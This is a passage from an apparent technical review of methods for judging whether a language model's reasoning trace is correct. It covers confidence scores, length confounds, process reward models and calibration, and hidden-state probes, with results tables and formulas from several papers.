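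The table compares the AUROC of a logistic regression on these profiles with that of Self-Certainty on GSM8K and on ProntoQA, a set of small logic puzzles.

| Model | GSM8K, profile | GSM8K, Self-Certainty | ProntoQA, profile | ProntoQA, Self-Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
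| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5B | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

The largest gains came from Llama 3.1, which has no reasoning training. For the two reasoning models in the last rows, the advantage was at most 0.08, and there was none for Qwen3 on GSM8K. The profile also benefited from correctness labels, which Self-Certainty does not use.

Grünefeld and colleagues report an AUROC of up to 0.801 on GSM8K using only the first 300 tokens. That figure is probably for Qwen2.5, the only model whose full-trace AUROC exceeded 0.8. A model without long-trace training may finish a school-level word problem in about 300 tokens, so this result is weak evidence that errors can be detected early in a trace of 8,000 tokens.

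The paper's abstract says that uncertainty falls more steeply in correct traces, but its discussion associates a steeper slope with wrong ones. The detailed results mostly support the abstract. Uncertainty was usually higher throughout wrong traces and usually fell less, with exceptions for the gradient measure. Correct and wrong traces also differed in how closely the curve followed a straight line, but the difference in Llama 3.1 was the reverse of that in the reasoning models. Length may also affect the slope, because if two curves fall by the same amount, the one that takes more tokens has a shallower slope per token.

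Liu and colleagues trained a small neural network, NeuralConf, to distinguish correct traces from incorrect ones using only the sequence of DeepConf token confidences for the last 2,048 tokens. The network does not see the question or the text. They trained it on 600 questions from each of three benchmarks, with 128 traces per question, and tested it on 300 others. Correct and incorrect traces formed more distinct clusters in the network's internal representation than in the raw sequences, which is what they mean by "confidence geometry". Training on correctness labels should produce some separation, but here it also held for questions the network had not seen.

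Windows of 64 tokens near the end of the trace separated correct from incorrect traces better than earlier windows did. Fu and colleagues also found that confidence at the end of the trace did well in their tests, while confidence at the start did not.

Weighting votes by the network's scores raised accuracy over the plain vote from 93.3% to 94.1% on GSM8K, from 94.7% to 94.9% on MATH and from 81.7% to 82.4% on MMLU. On 300 test questions, these gains amount to one or two extra correct answers per benchmark. On ReClor, a harder set of logical reading questions, the scores were only modestly better than chance for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and clearly better for a 7-billion-parameter one.

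Liu and colleagues did not compare NeuralConf with trace length. When a trace is shorter than 2,048 tokens, the input includes its beginning, so the network could learn to recognise short traces. Mallappa found that 75% of the same model's completed traces on GSM8K and 44% on MATH500 were shorter than 2,048 tokens.

### Is length a sign of reasoning training?

Wrong traces tend to be longer, so trace length can serve as a confidence score, with shorter traces ranked as more likely to be correct. Devic and colleagues (2026), as summarised by Althoubi, tested this score on ten knowledge and multiple-choice benchmarks. Its AUROC was 0.62 to 0.79 for reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for base models, and they concluded that reasoning training makes length informative.

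Althoubi disputes the explanation. On MATH-500, length had an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.93 for all eight model configurations, averaging 0.872 with reasoning enabled and 0.878 without it. The AUROC was highest for Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training. Althoubi attributes the difference from the earlier study to question type. Length varies widely with difficulty on open-ended mathematics, where the AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.97, and much less on multiple-choice questions, where the AUROC ranged from 0.52 to 0.80.

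This shows that length can be a strong signal without reasoning training, at least on mathematics. Training could still have an effect on multiple-choice questions, where Devic and colleagues measured one. Switching thinking on also raised the MATH-500 figure slightly for both Qwen3 models, from 0.838 to 0.868 for the 8B version and from 0.854 to 0.865 for the 32B, so both claims could be partly right.

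Truncation can make trace length look like a better predictor of errors than it is. A trace that reaches the token limit without an answer counts as wrong and is also among the longest. With thinking on, 28% of Qwen3-8B's wrong samples on AIME had no answer, so some of the errors that length detects there are traces that ran out of tokens.

Length also transfers poorly between benchmarks. For all eight configurations, the AUROC of length was 0.08 to 0.22 lower on the other four benchmarks than on MATH-500. A length threshold chosen on one kind of question is therefore likely to fail on another.

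### DeepConf with length removed

Mallappa tested whether DeepConf's lowest group confidence predicts correctness only because it correlates with trace length. The test used 16 traces for each of 200 MATH500 questions and 300 GSM8K questions. The AUROC compares only traces for the same question, so distinguishing hard questions from easy ones doesn't raise it. The comparison excludes traces that ran out of tokens.

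Mallappa fitted a line that predicts a trace's score from the logarithm of its length, relative to other traces for the same question, then used the residuals to compute a length-removed AUROC.

| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest trace first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest group confidence | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest group confidence, length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Ranking by length did better than DeepConf's score on MATH500 and about as well on GSM8K. With length removed, DeepConf's score was no better than chance. Only 31 MATH500 questions had both right and wrong traces, so the 95% interval there is wide, from 0.37 to 0.61, and a modest signal could remain. The GSM8K interval is narrower, from 0.46 to 0.58.

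Part of the cause is that the score is a minimum, and a longer trace has more windows and therefore more chances of a low one. In the same way, the lowest of two dice rolls averages 2.5 and the lowest of six averages 1.4. Mallappa found that most of the variation in token confidence consists of slow drifts over hundreds of tokens, which remain after averaging over 2,048 tokens. If confidence varied independently from token to token, the averaging would shrink its fluctuations by a factor of about 45, and the minimum would hardly depend on length.

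Mallappa then confirmed the effect within single traces, so differences between questions or traces could not explain it. As the prefix grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the lowest group confidence fell by 0.74 on MATH500. When Mallappa shuffled the tokens' confidence values, which destroys the drifts, the drop was only 0.15. For an artificial signal that had the same drifts but was otherwise random, the drop was 1.10. The drifts alone can therefore produce a decline at least as large as the real one.

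This explanation applies to minimum-based scores. Tail confidence averages a fixed number of tokens for any trace longer than the window, so it does not fall simply because a trace has more windows. The audit also used one small model on fairly easy mathematics, whereas DeepConf's largest gains came from an 8-billion-parameter model on competition problems. Mallappa's results are a reason to check first whether trace length produced those gains, but they don't show that it did.

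### Length-matched evaluation

Another way to control for length is to compare only traces of similar length. Suppose 80 of 100 short traces are correct, but only 40 of 100 long ones are. A score that only records whether a trace is short has an AUROC of 0.71 over all 200 traces, because short traces are more often correct. Within either group, every trace gets the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. A score whose AUROC stays above 0.5 within each group contains information that length does not.

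Braun and colleagues describe several ways to control for output length, including grouping outputs by word count, subtracting a fitted length trend from the score, and building test sets in which right and wrong answers have similar lengths. Their score beat established baselines with and without length controlled, across three reasoning models and four benchmarks.

Ordinary results are enough for someone who only wants to predict whether an answer is right. Length can be a useful signal for that, since a model may write more because it is struggling. Length-controlled results show whether a more complicated score adds anything to counting tokens. In Mallappa's tests, wrong traces had slightly more rapid fluctuation in confidence from token to token, and a score based on this kept an AUROC of about 0.55 on both benchmarks after controlling for length. Combining it with length did not improve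 on length alone.

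## Scoring individual steps with process reward models

Token probabilities and sampled answers both come from the model that wrote the trace, so they can miss a mistake that the model makes consistently. A process reward model (PRM) is a separate model that reads the trace and scores each step, so it can give a low score to a step that the first model wrote with near certainty. But it may share the first model's mistakes, especially if both learned from similar data.

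### What a PRM reads and returns

A PRM takes a question $x$ and the steps $s_1,\dots,s_T$ of a trace, and returns a score between 0 and 1 for each step. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, describe a typical design. They insert a marker after every step and compare the model's raw scores $z$ for the words "Yes" and "No" at that marker:

$$r_t=\frac{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}+e^{z_{\text{No}}}}.$$

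The PRM processes the trace from left to right, so $r_t$ depends only on the question and the steps up to $t$. This means a single pass gives all the scores, even on an unfinished trace. But a later step can't change the score of an earlier one, even if it shows that the earlier step was wrong.

*R-PRM* (2025) has the PRM write an analysis of each step before answering yes or no on whether the step is correct. The analysis covers the earlier steps, the purpose and data of the current one, and its calculations. Generating this text for every step takes more compute than answering directly.

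Training uses a label $c_t$ for each step and minimises the cross-entropy

$$-c_t\ln r_t-(1-c_t)\ln(1-r_t).$$

For a group of steps that the PRM cannot distinguish, this loss is lowest when $r_t$ equals their average label, so the meaning of the score depends on what the labels record.

### Human marks and rollout shares

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trace the method to *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* by Uesato and colleagues (2022) and *Let's Verify Step by Step* by Lightman and colleagues (2023), which both trained on individual steps that people had marked as right or wrong. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that such marks are extremely expensive to collect. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) therefore replaced the annotators with rollouts, the continuations from a prefix that branching methods also use. If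 $K$ of $N$ rollouts from a step reach the correct answer, the step's label is $K/N$.

Human marks record whether a step is valid, while rollout shares record whether the trace is likely to end well. The two can differ greatly, as these invented cases show:

| Step | Human mark | Share of rollouts that end correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first step on a problem the model rarely solves | 1 | 0.05 |
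| Arithmetic slip that the model usually notices and fixes | 0 | 0.88 |
| Correct step near the end of a sound solution | 1 | 0.98 |

The share of rollouts that reach a correct answer estimates the probability of success given the prefix, so it is the score needed to decide whether to continue a trace. Finding the flaw in an argument requires human labels of the individual steps.

Some researchers treat the middle case as a labelling error. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to find rollouts that succeeded only because a later step corrected the one being scored, and counts those rollouts as failures. If 14 of 16 rollouts succeed, 13 of them by correcting the step, the label falls from 0.88 to 0.06. The new label is a better guide to whether the step is valid, but a worse estimate of the chance of success.

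### From step scores to a trace score

To turn the scores of $T$ steps into one score for the trace, one can take the lowest score, the product, the last score or the average. The table applies each rule to three traces.

| Trace | Minimum | Product | Last step | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 steps at 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 60 steps at 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 29 steps at 0.98, and the tenth at 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

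In the first trace, each of the thirty steps scores 0.98, but the product of the scores is only about 0.55. If each score is the probability that a step is valid given that all the earlier ones are, this product is the probability that the trace contains no error, and the minimum score of 0.98 is only an upper limit on it. But the product also magnifies small errors in the scores. If the true probability for each step were 0.995, the product should be 0.86.

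Multiplying the step scores is wrong if each score estimates the share of rollouts from that step that reach the correct answer. Suppose a model succeeds from every prefix of a three-step trace with probability 0.8. The product is 0.51 because it counts the same uncertainty three times, while the last score alone gives the correct 0.8. Using the last score works only if the PRM still scores steps low long after an error. A single bad step barely changes the average score, a weakness Fu and colleagues also found in averaging token confidence.

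Agnihotri and Kapoor ask a judge model which step contains the first error, with "none" as one of the options. They use the probability the judge assigns to "none" as a score for the whole trace. On 4,451 answers by a 1.7-billion-parameter model to problems it usually fails, this score had an AUROC of 0.78.

### Corrected mistakes and unclear boundaries

Taking the minimum or the product of the step scores assumes that a bad step invalidates everything after it. If a PRM gives 0.05 to the error 17 × 24 = 398, which the model later corrects to 408, neither the minimum nor the product can exceed 0.05, however good the other steps are. A long reasoning trace may contain many such corrections, so these rules can penalise a model for checking its work.

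The labels can contain the same assumption. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) marks a prefix as wrong if it contains an error anywhere, on the grounds that later steps inherit the error and their individual correctness is no longer well defined. This rule suits a solution that never backtracks. In the trace above, it would mark every prefix after 398 as wrong, including the one that ends in the correct answer.

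One remedy is to label corrected steps separately. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains models to write three types of step: ordinary solution steps, steps that flag the previous one as wrong, and corrected versions. A scoring rule could then drop the replaced step before taking the minimum score. In ordinary traces, though, a program would first have to work out which step replaces which.

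*ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) adapts the scores to long thinking traces. Each step's score combines its logical quality, its agreement with the final response and its coherence with the previous step. The method measures coherence by comparing numerical representations of neighbouring steps and contrasting them with steps from unrelated traces. This probably detects a change of subject better than a faulty inference, since two steps can discuss the same quantity and still contradict each other. To score the whole trace, the method also extracts its general strategy and tests whether the model can solve the problem by following it.

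All of these methods need a rule for where a step ends. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) moves each boundary to the next line break, while Agnihotri and Kapoor split at blank lines and merge the pieces into at most 30 steps. If merging turns 60 steps into 30 and the PRM still gives each one 0.98, the product of the scores rises from 0.30 to 0.55. Merging can also put 398 and its correction in the same step, and the PRM may then score that step highly because it ends with the right number.

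### How far PRM scores overstate success

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) measured how well PRM scores match the probability that a model will finish a trace correctly. They generated traces, cut each one after every step, sampled continuations from each prefix and recorded the share that ended correctly. They compared this share with the PRM's score. The tests used text-only mathematics problems and six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, including two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

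The main PRM, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, usually scored steps too high, especially for weak models and hard problems. This is partly because its training labels combine several sources instead of recording only the share of rollouts that succeed, so a score of 0.95 may be a reasonable judgement of the step but too high as a forecast of success. The labels can't be the whole explanation, because the PRM from *Math-Shepherd*, which was trained on rollouts, also scored steps too high.

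To correct the scores, Park and colleagues collected prefixes and success shares from 500 questions in the MATH training set. They replaced the PRM's output layer with one that predicts several quantiles of the success probability, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% points, and trained only that layer. For a quantile $\beta$, a prediction $\hat r$ and an observed share $\tilde p$, the loss is

$$\beta\max(0,\tilde p-\hat r)+(1-\beta)\max(0,\hat r-\tilde p).$$

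With $\beta=0.1$, the loss is 0.09 for a prediction that is 0.1 too high but only 0.01 for one that is 0.1 too low. Training therefore pushes the prediction down until about 90% of the observed shares lie above it.

The table shows the calibration error of the median prediction before and after this training. The AIME questions come from 2024 and 2025 and are harder than the MATH questions used for calibration.

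| Model writing the traces | MATH500, ECE | MATH500, Brier | AIME, ECE | AIME, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.279 → 0.094 | 0.241 → 0.069 | 0.236 → 0.004 | 0.194 → 0.003 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.237 → 0.152 | 0.205 → 0.121 | 0.284 → 0.078 | 0.227 → 0.041 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 0.155 → 0.141 | 0.154 → 0.127 | 0.401 → 0.087 | 0.330 → 0.073 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.098 → 0.086 | 0.101 → 0.082 | 0.355 → 0.098 | 0.289 → 0.072 |
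| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Llama 8B | 0.131 → 0.091 | 0.161 → 0.089 | 0.476 → 0.076 | 0.385 → 0.078 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, Qwen 7B | 0.110 → 0.086 | 0.148 → 0.083 | 0.508 → 0.069 | 0.414 → 0.069 |

The uncorrected scores were worst calibrated for the two reasoning models on AIME, with an ECE of about 0.5. After correction, the ECE was below 0.1 for every model on that benchmark. Temperature scaling and other standard methods worked less well on AIME. They apply one correction to all scores, so they can't adjust for question type or step position.

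The AIME results look better than they are. Llama 3.2 1B solved only 0.4% of the AIME questions, so a PRM that always predicted a value near zero would also have an ECE of about 0.004. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a PRM can get a low ECE by collapsing in this way. On MATH500, the gains were small for the Qwen models without reasoning training, and a variant of ECE that weights every bin equally got slightly worse for two of the six models. The tables do not include AUROC, so they do not show whether the corrected scores also rank prefixes better.

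### Using the corrected scores to allocate compute

If a single trace is right with probability $p$, the number of traces needed to get at least one right answer with probability $C$ is

$$N=\frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)},$$

rounded up. For $C=0.99$, this gives 2 traces when $p$ is 0.9, 7 when it is 0.5 and 90 when it is 0.05. Overestimating $p$ therefore leads to far too few traces on hard questions. For this reason, Park and colleagues use the 10% quantile in place of the median. The formula also assumes that the PRM can pick out the right trace once it exists, which real PRMs often can't.

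They compared this rule with Best-of-N, which samples a fixed number of traces, here 64, and returns the one with the highest PRM score. With uncorrected scores, the rule allowed about one trace per MATH500 question, so accuracy stayed at the level of a single trace. With corrected scores, the distilled Qwen model reached 85.7% accuracy using 31% of the traces, compared with 86.4% using all 64 and 75.6% using one.

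On AIME, the rule saved almost nothing, because for nearly every model it assigned questions 91% to 100% of the maximum. Accuracy still fell from 26.7% to 18.0% for the distilled Qwen model and rose from 11.7% to 18.9% for Qwen2.5-Math 7B. The benchmark has only 60 questions, so much of these changes is probably noise.

Park and colleagues also tested beam search, which generates several candidates for each next step and keeps the ones with the highest PRM scores. For the distilled Llama model on MATH500, ordinary beam search reached 70.2%, compared with 67.3% for a single trace and 82.4% for Best-of-N. Generating fewer candidates per step raised accuracy to 85.4% with 40% of the compute. Ordinary beam search may have done worse than Best-of-N, which scores finished traces, because PRM scores are less dependable on the unfinished steps of a long reasoning trace.

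### Predicting a range instead of a point

A step's label, the share of rollouts from that step that reach a correct answer, is only an estimate of the true chance of success. With 16 rollouts and a true chance of 0.5, labels of 0.375 and 0.625 are both common. Standard training treats each label as exact.

BetaPRM, the method of Li, Huang and colleagues, instead predicts a Beta distribution over the success probability. The distribution has a mean $\mu$, which serves as the usual score, and a concentration $\kappa$, which sets how narrow it is. Its standard deviation is

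$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}.$$

Training maximises the probability of the observed count. With $\alpha=\mu\kappa$, $\beta=(1-\mu)\kappa$ and $B$ the Beta function, the probability of $K$ successes in $N$ rollouts is

$$\binom{N}{K}\frac{B(K+\alpha,\,N-K+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}.$$

If the predicted mean is 0.75 and $\kappa$ is very large, 12 successes in 16 rollouts have a probability of 0.23 and 8 successes only 0.02. If $\kappa$ is 4, the probabilities are 0.09 and 0.05. A high $\kappa$ therefore raises the probability of the observed outcomes when the prediction is accurate and lowers it sharply when it isn't, so the PRM learns to keep $\kappa$ low on prefixes whose outcomes it predicts badly. An extra penalty discourages a high $\kappa$ when the mean differs from the observed share of successes.

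The tests used benchmarks whose questions combine text and pictures, and vision-language models without long reasoning traces. Each PRM chose among the same 16 answers to each question. The standard PRM chose the answer with the highest average step score, while BetaPRM also subtracted a penalty for the share of steps with a large $\sigma$. Averaged over four benchmarks, BetaPRM's choices were more accurate by 1.3 to 3.4 points, depending on the model used as the PRM. The two kinds of PRM were about equally good at finding wrong steps, so the gain came from choosing between whole answers.

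Li, Huang and colleagues also used $\sigma$ to decide when to stop sampling. Their procedure starts with a few answers and stops if the best answer's pessimistic score exceeds every other answer's optimistic score. Otherwise, it takes a strong competitor, cuts it at the earliest weak step and samples new continuations from there. Compared with always generating 16 answers, this used 17% to 34% fewer tokens and raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.0 points. When they instead computed the uncertainty from a standard PRM's score as $\sqrt{\mu(1-\mu)}$, accuracy was lower in all eight comparisons and token use was higher in seven. The learned concentration therefore adds information beyond the score itself.

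### When a weaker model continues the trace

Rollout labels depend on the model that writes the continuations. A strong model may recover from a prefix that a weaker one can't finish. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error of a PRM score $r$ accordingly. If $q_1$ is the success probability of the model that produced the labels and $q_2$ that of the model in use, then

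$$r-q_2=(r-q_1)+(q_1-q_2).$$

Suppose the PRM gives a prefix a score of 0.8, the labelling model succeeds from that prefix 70% of the time, and the model in use succeeds 40% of the time. Of the total error of 0.4, 0.1 comes from the PRM overestimating the labelling model's success rate and 0.3 comes from the change of model. BetaPRM's concentration addresses only the first part.

BayesianPRM trains several scoring heads on a shared model. A small network learns from held-out rollout counts how much weight to give each head for a given prefix. BayesianPRM then multiplies each weight by $e^{-r/\beta_2}$, where $r$ is the head's score and $\beta_2$ is a constant, which favors heads with lower scores. If two equally weighted heads predict 0.9 and 0.5 and $\beta_2$ is 0.5, the combined score drops from 0.70 to 0.62. This adjustment lowers the combined score whenever the heads disagree, whichever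 model wrote the steps, so it could make scores too low for a model stronger than the one that produced the labels.

The table gives averages over four multimodal benchmarks, with all answers from InternVL3-8B, a vision-language model.

| Method | ECE | Brier score | Accuracy, choosing among 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | – | – | 54.3% |
| Standard PRM | 0.257 | 0.209 | 55.0% |
| BetaPRM | 0.286 | 0.225 | 55.7% |
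| BayesianPRM | 0.186 | 0.173 | 56.5% |

BetaPRM was slightly worse calibrated than the standard PRM but chose slightly better answers, which is possible because the choice depends only on the order of the scores. BayesianPRM was best on both calibration and accuracy, though its ECE of 0.186 is still large. The differences in accuracy are also small compared with the variation between training runs, which was about 0.5 to 1.5 points on individual benchmarks. A single answer was right 51.8% of the time, and the plain vote, which needs no second model, achieves more than half of the best method's gain over that. The standard PRM did worse than the vote on two of the four benchmarks.

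### Calibrating judgements of validity with 100 labels

Agnihotri and Kapoor work at FuturixAI and tested the company's own judge, a model of 26 billion parameters that reads a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each. To score a step, they ask it whether the step is correct. They ask with the options in both orders, average the two results to remove any preference for a position, and correct the average $p$ with two fitted numbers $a$ and $b$:

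$$r=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a\ln\frac{p}{1-p}+b)}}.$$

The test set was ProcessBench, which has 3,400 text-only mathematics solutions whose steps people have marked. Fitting $a$ and $b$ on 100 labeled solutions, each with about five marked steps, reduced the judge's step-level ECE from 0.073 to 0.011.

| Scores after fitting on 100 labels | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FuturixAI's judge | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.972 |
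| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.012 | 0.051 | 0.954 |
| Judge's base model, without the added training | 0.015 | 0.058 | 0.940 |

All three have nearly the same ECE, so the low value mostly reflects the fitting, as Agnihotri and Kapoor point out. The judge has a better Brier score and AUROC, but its advantage is moderate for a model almost four times as large as the PRM.

The 0.011 is not directly comparable with the 0.07 to 0.15 that Park and colleagues reached for most models. Human marks on ProcessBench record whether a step is valid, while Park and colleagues predicted whether the trace would reach a correct answer. Solutions of about five steps are also much easier to judge than traces of thousands of tokens, and the judge accepts at most 8,192 tokens.

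Agnihotri and Kapoor connected the two kinds of label in a separate test on 800 failed answers. They had the original model retry each problem from just before the step that the judge flagged, and again from just after it. The model succeeded in 13.3% of attempts from before the step and 6.9% from after it. With a randomly chosen step, the rates were 9.1% and 9.7%. The flagged steps therefore made success less likely, but the model sometimes recovered from them.

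Calibration also depends on the kind of question. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted the correction for the judge's verdicts on final answers using mathematics problems of mixed difficulty. On problems the model usually failed, the average verdict was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were right. On programming tasks, the ECE was 0.142, and refitting on 100 programming answers lowered it to 0.090.

### Checking whether the steps support the conclusion

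The steps in a trace can each be plausible without leading to its answer. *ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores the relations between steps. It splits a trace into claims and a conclusion, and a stronger language model judges whether each claim is supported by the source text, fits the claims before it and helps to establish the conclusion. ChainUQ first computes a confidence score from the hidden states of the model that wrote the trace, then adjusts it using these judgements, token probabilities and other features of the trace.

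The tests used text-only question answering with traces from Llama 3.1 8B, which has no reasoning training. On HotpotQA, the hidden-state score had an AUROC of 0.759, against 0.749 for the best earlier method. The second stage made a much larger difference. It had an ECE of 0.011 and a Brier score of 0.049, against 0.020 and 0.157 for isotonic regression, a standard way of rescaling a single score.

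That Brier score is surprisingly low. About three-quarters of the answers were right, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.75 would score about 0.19. A score of 0.049 requires almost complete separation of right from wrong answers, far more than an AUROC of 0.759 implies. This may be because the same judge rates the steps and decides whether the final answer is correct, so the second stage could be learning to predict the judge's verdict on the answer from its verdicts on the steps. Yu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the method inherits the judge's errors and biases. The gain also varied across datasets. On StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions each require several facts, the Brier score improved only from 0.111 to 0.109.

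## Reading correctness from hidden states in mid-trace

A process reward model must process the whole trace with its own weights. A probe avoids this second pass because it uses the hidden states that the reasoning model already computed while generating the trace.

### Building a probe from intermediate answers

A model often reaches an answer more than once in a long trace. It may arrive at 12, write "wait", try another method and arrive at 15. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) turned these intermediate answers into training examples in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*. They split each trace into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check". Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted each chunk's answer and compared it with the known solution. They merged chunks without an answer into the nearest chunk that had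 one.

Each chunk $i$ gives one example. The input $e_i$ is the last layer's hidden state at the chunk's last token, and the label is 1 if the chunk's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The probe computes

$$p_i=\sigma\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(e_iW_1+b_1)\,W_2+b_2\bigr),$$

where training sets the weights $W$ and $b$, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Zhang and colleagues also tried probes without the middle layer, which simply take a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries. Their selection rule favored small probes and chose this simpler form in 15 of 24 cases.

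Strong models get most intermediate answers right, so the training loss gives right answers a different weight, $\omega$, from wrong ones. This changes the meaning of the score. If a share $q$ of similar chunks is right, the loss is lowest at

$$p=\frac{\omega q}{\omega q+1-q}.$$

About 77% of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's training chunks on MATH were correct, so a weight that balanced the two classes would turn a 77% chance of being correct into a score of 0.5. The weights chosen in the hyperparameter search were between about 0.55 and 1.23, fairly close to the weight of 1 in an unweighted loss. This probably helps explain why the scores were often well calibrated.

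A probe's training label determines what it estimates, as with process reward models. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compares three labels: whether the final answer is right, the share of rollouts from the prefix that succeed, and the step at which the trace fails. Zhang and colleagues' label concerns only the answer the trace has just reached, so a low score may come just before the model corrects itself.

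### Accuracy and transfer

Zhang and colleagues trained separate probes for six open-weight reasoning models. Five, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, were trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, and the sixth, QwQ-32B, was trained with reinforcement learning. The questions came from GSM8K, MATH, AIME and KnowLogic, a set of synthetic multiple-choice logic questions. The table gives the AUROC for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with the ECE in brackets.

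| Training questions | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on MATH | Tested on AIME | Tested on KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| AIME | – | – | 0.80 (0.10) | – |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

Probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH but poorly from mathematics to logic. On AIME, probes trained on other datasets still ranked answers fairly well, but their confidence was very poorly calibrated. One likely reason is that right answers are much rarer on AIME. The AIME probe's accuracy, precision and recall imply that only about 12% of the test answers were right, compared with about 70% on MATH, so a probe trained on easier questions would be overconfident.

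The AIME results are also the least certain, because each model's test set had at most 30 questions. The 8-billion-parameter model's own AIME probe classified 85% of the test answers correctly, slightly below the accuracy of labeling every answer incorrect.

Across 24 combinations of model and dataset, probes tested on the dataset they were trained on had an ECE between 0.01 and 0.14. QwQ-32B's probe on GSM8K had an ECE of 0.03, but it accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong, so its 83% accuracy was about the same as the share of answers that were right.

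### Question difficulty as an alternative explanation

These AUROC values compare chunks from different questions, so they may partly reflect question difficulty. Suppose half of the chunks come from easy questions, where 90% of intermediate answers are right, and half from hard ones, where 40% are. A score that records only whether the question is easy would have an AUROC of 0.77, even though it would give every answer to the same question the same score.

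Hidden states contain information about difficulty before the model writes anything. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) trained probes on the states that precede generation to predict which questions GPT-OSS-20B would fail by majority vote over five answers. The probes did better than human difficulty ratings at low, medium and high reasoning settings. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier work in which a probe on the state just after the question predicted success on trivia but did less well on mathematical reasoning.

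Comparing only chunks from the same question, as Mallappa did with traces when testing DeepConf, would separate the two explanations. Zhang and colleagues do not report this comparison, but they measured how the signal changes within a chunk. They trained a probe for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the hidden state at the end of each paragraph to predict whether the next answer would be correct. Accuracy on MATH peaked at 79%. It was 14% lower a tenth of the way through a chunk, 10% lower halfway through, and 5% lower just before the end.

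The probe's accuracy rose as the answer approached, which difficulty alone can't explain. But about 70% of the MATH test answers were right, so halfway through a chunk the probe was about as accurate as always predicting success. The early signal may still help to rank answers, but it is too weak for accepting or rejecting individual ones.

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) offers a different kind of evidence that hidden states contain more than the written answer. The researchers copied the hidden state of a single token from a written chain of thought into a second run, in which the same model answered the same GSM8K question directly. With the copied state, the model often answered correctly, even when the original chain had ended in a wrong answer. The models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, had no reasoning training.

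### Predicting the answer the model will give

A probe can also predict which answer the model will give, whether or not it is right. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this with DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B. Both models answered four-option questions from GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the broad MMLU exam. The label was the option the model eventually chose.

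A linear probe on a single token's hidden state had an accuracy of only 32% for DeepSeek-R1, barely above chance. The team therefore used an attention probe, which combines the hidden states of all tokens so far. In its usual form, it computes

$$\hat p(\cdot\mid x,s)=\mathrm{softmax}\Bigl(\sum_t w_t\,Vh_t\Bigr),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{q\cdot h_t}}{\sum_u e^{q\cdot h_u}},$$

where $h_t$ is the hidden state at token $t$ of the prefix. The vector $q$, which training sets, decides how much each token counts, and the matrix $V$ turns the weighted average into a score for each option. Averaged over all positions in the trace, this probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final choice with 88% accuracy on MMLU-Redux. With random training labels, accuracy fell to 28%, so the probe was not solving the questions itself.

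Like branching methods, this probe estimates $p(a\mid x,s)$, but it needs no continuations once trained. It also shares their limit of predicting which answer the model will give, not whether that answer is correct. If a model reliably chooses B on a question whose answer is C, a perfect answer probe assigns B a probability near 1 throughout the trace, whereas a perfect correctness probe would assign B a score near 0.

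One of the paper's examples shows why the two should not be confused. Asked what a line of Python 3 code prints, DeepSeek-R1 at first favored option B, which follows Python 2 syntax, and the answer probe's confidence in B rose to 90%. Step 38 of the trace covered the difference between Python 2 and Python 3, and both the text and the probe moved away from B.

### Easy questions, hard questions and the written text

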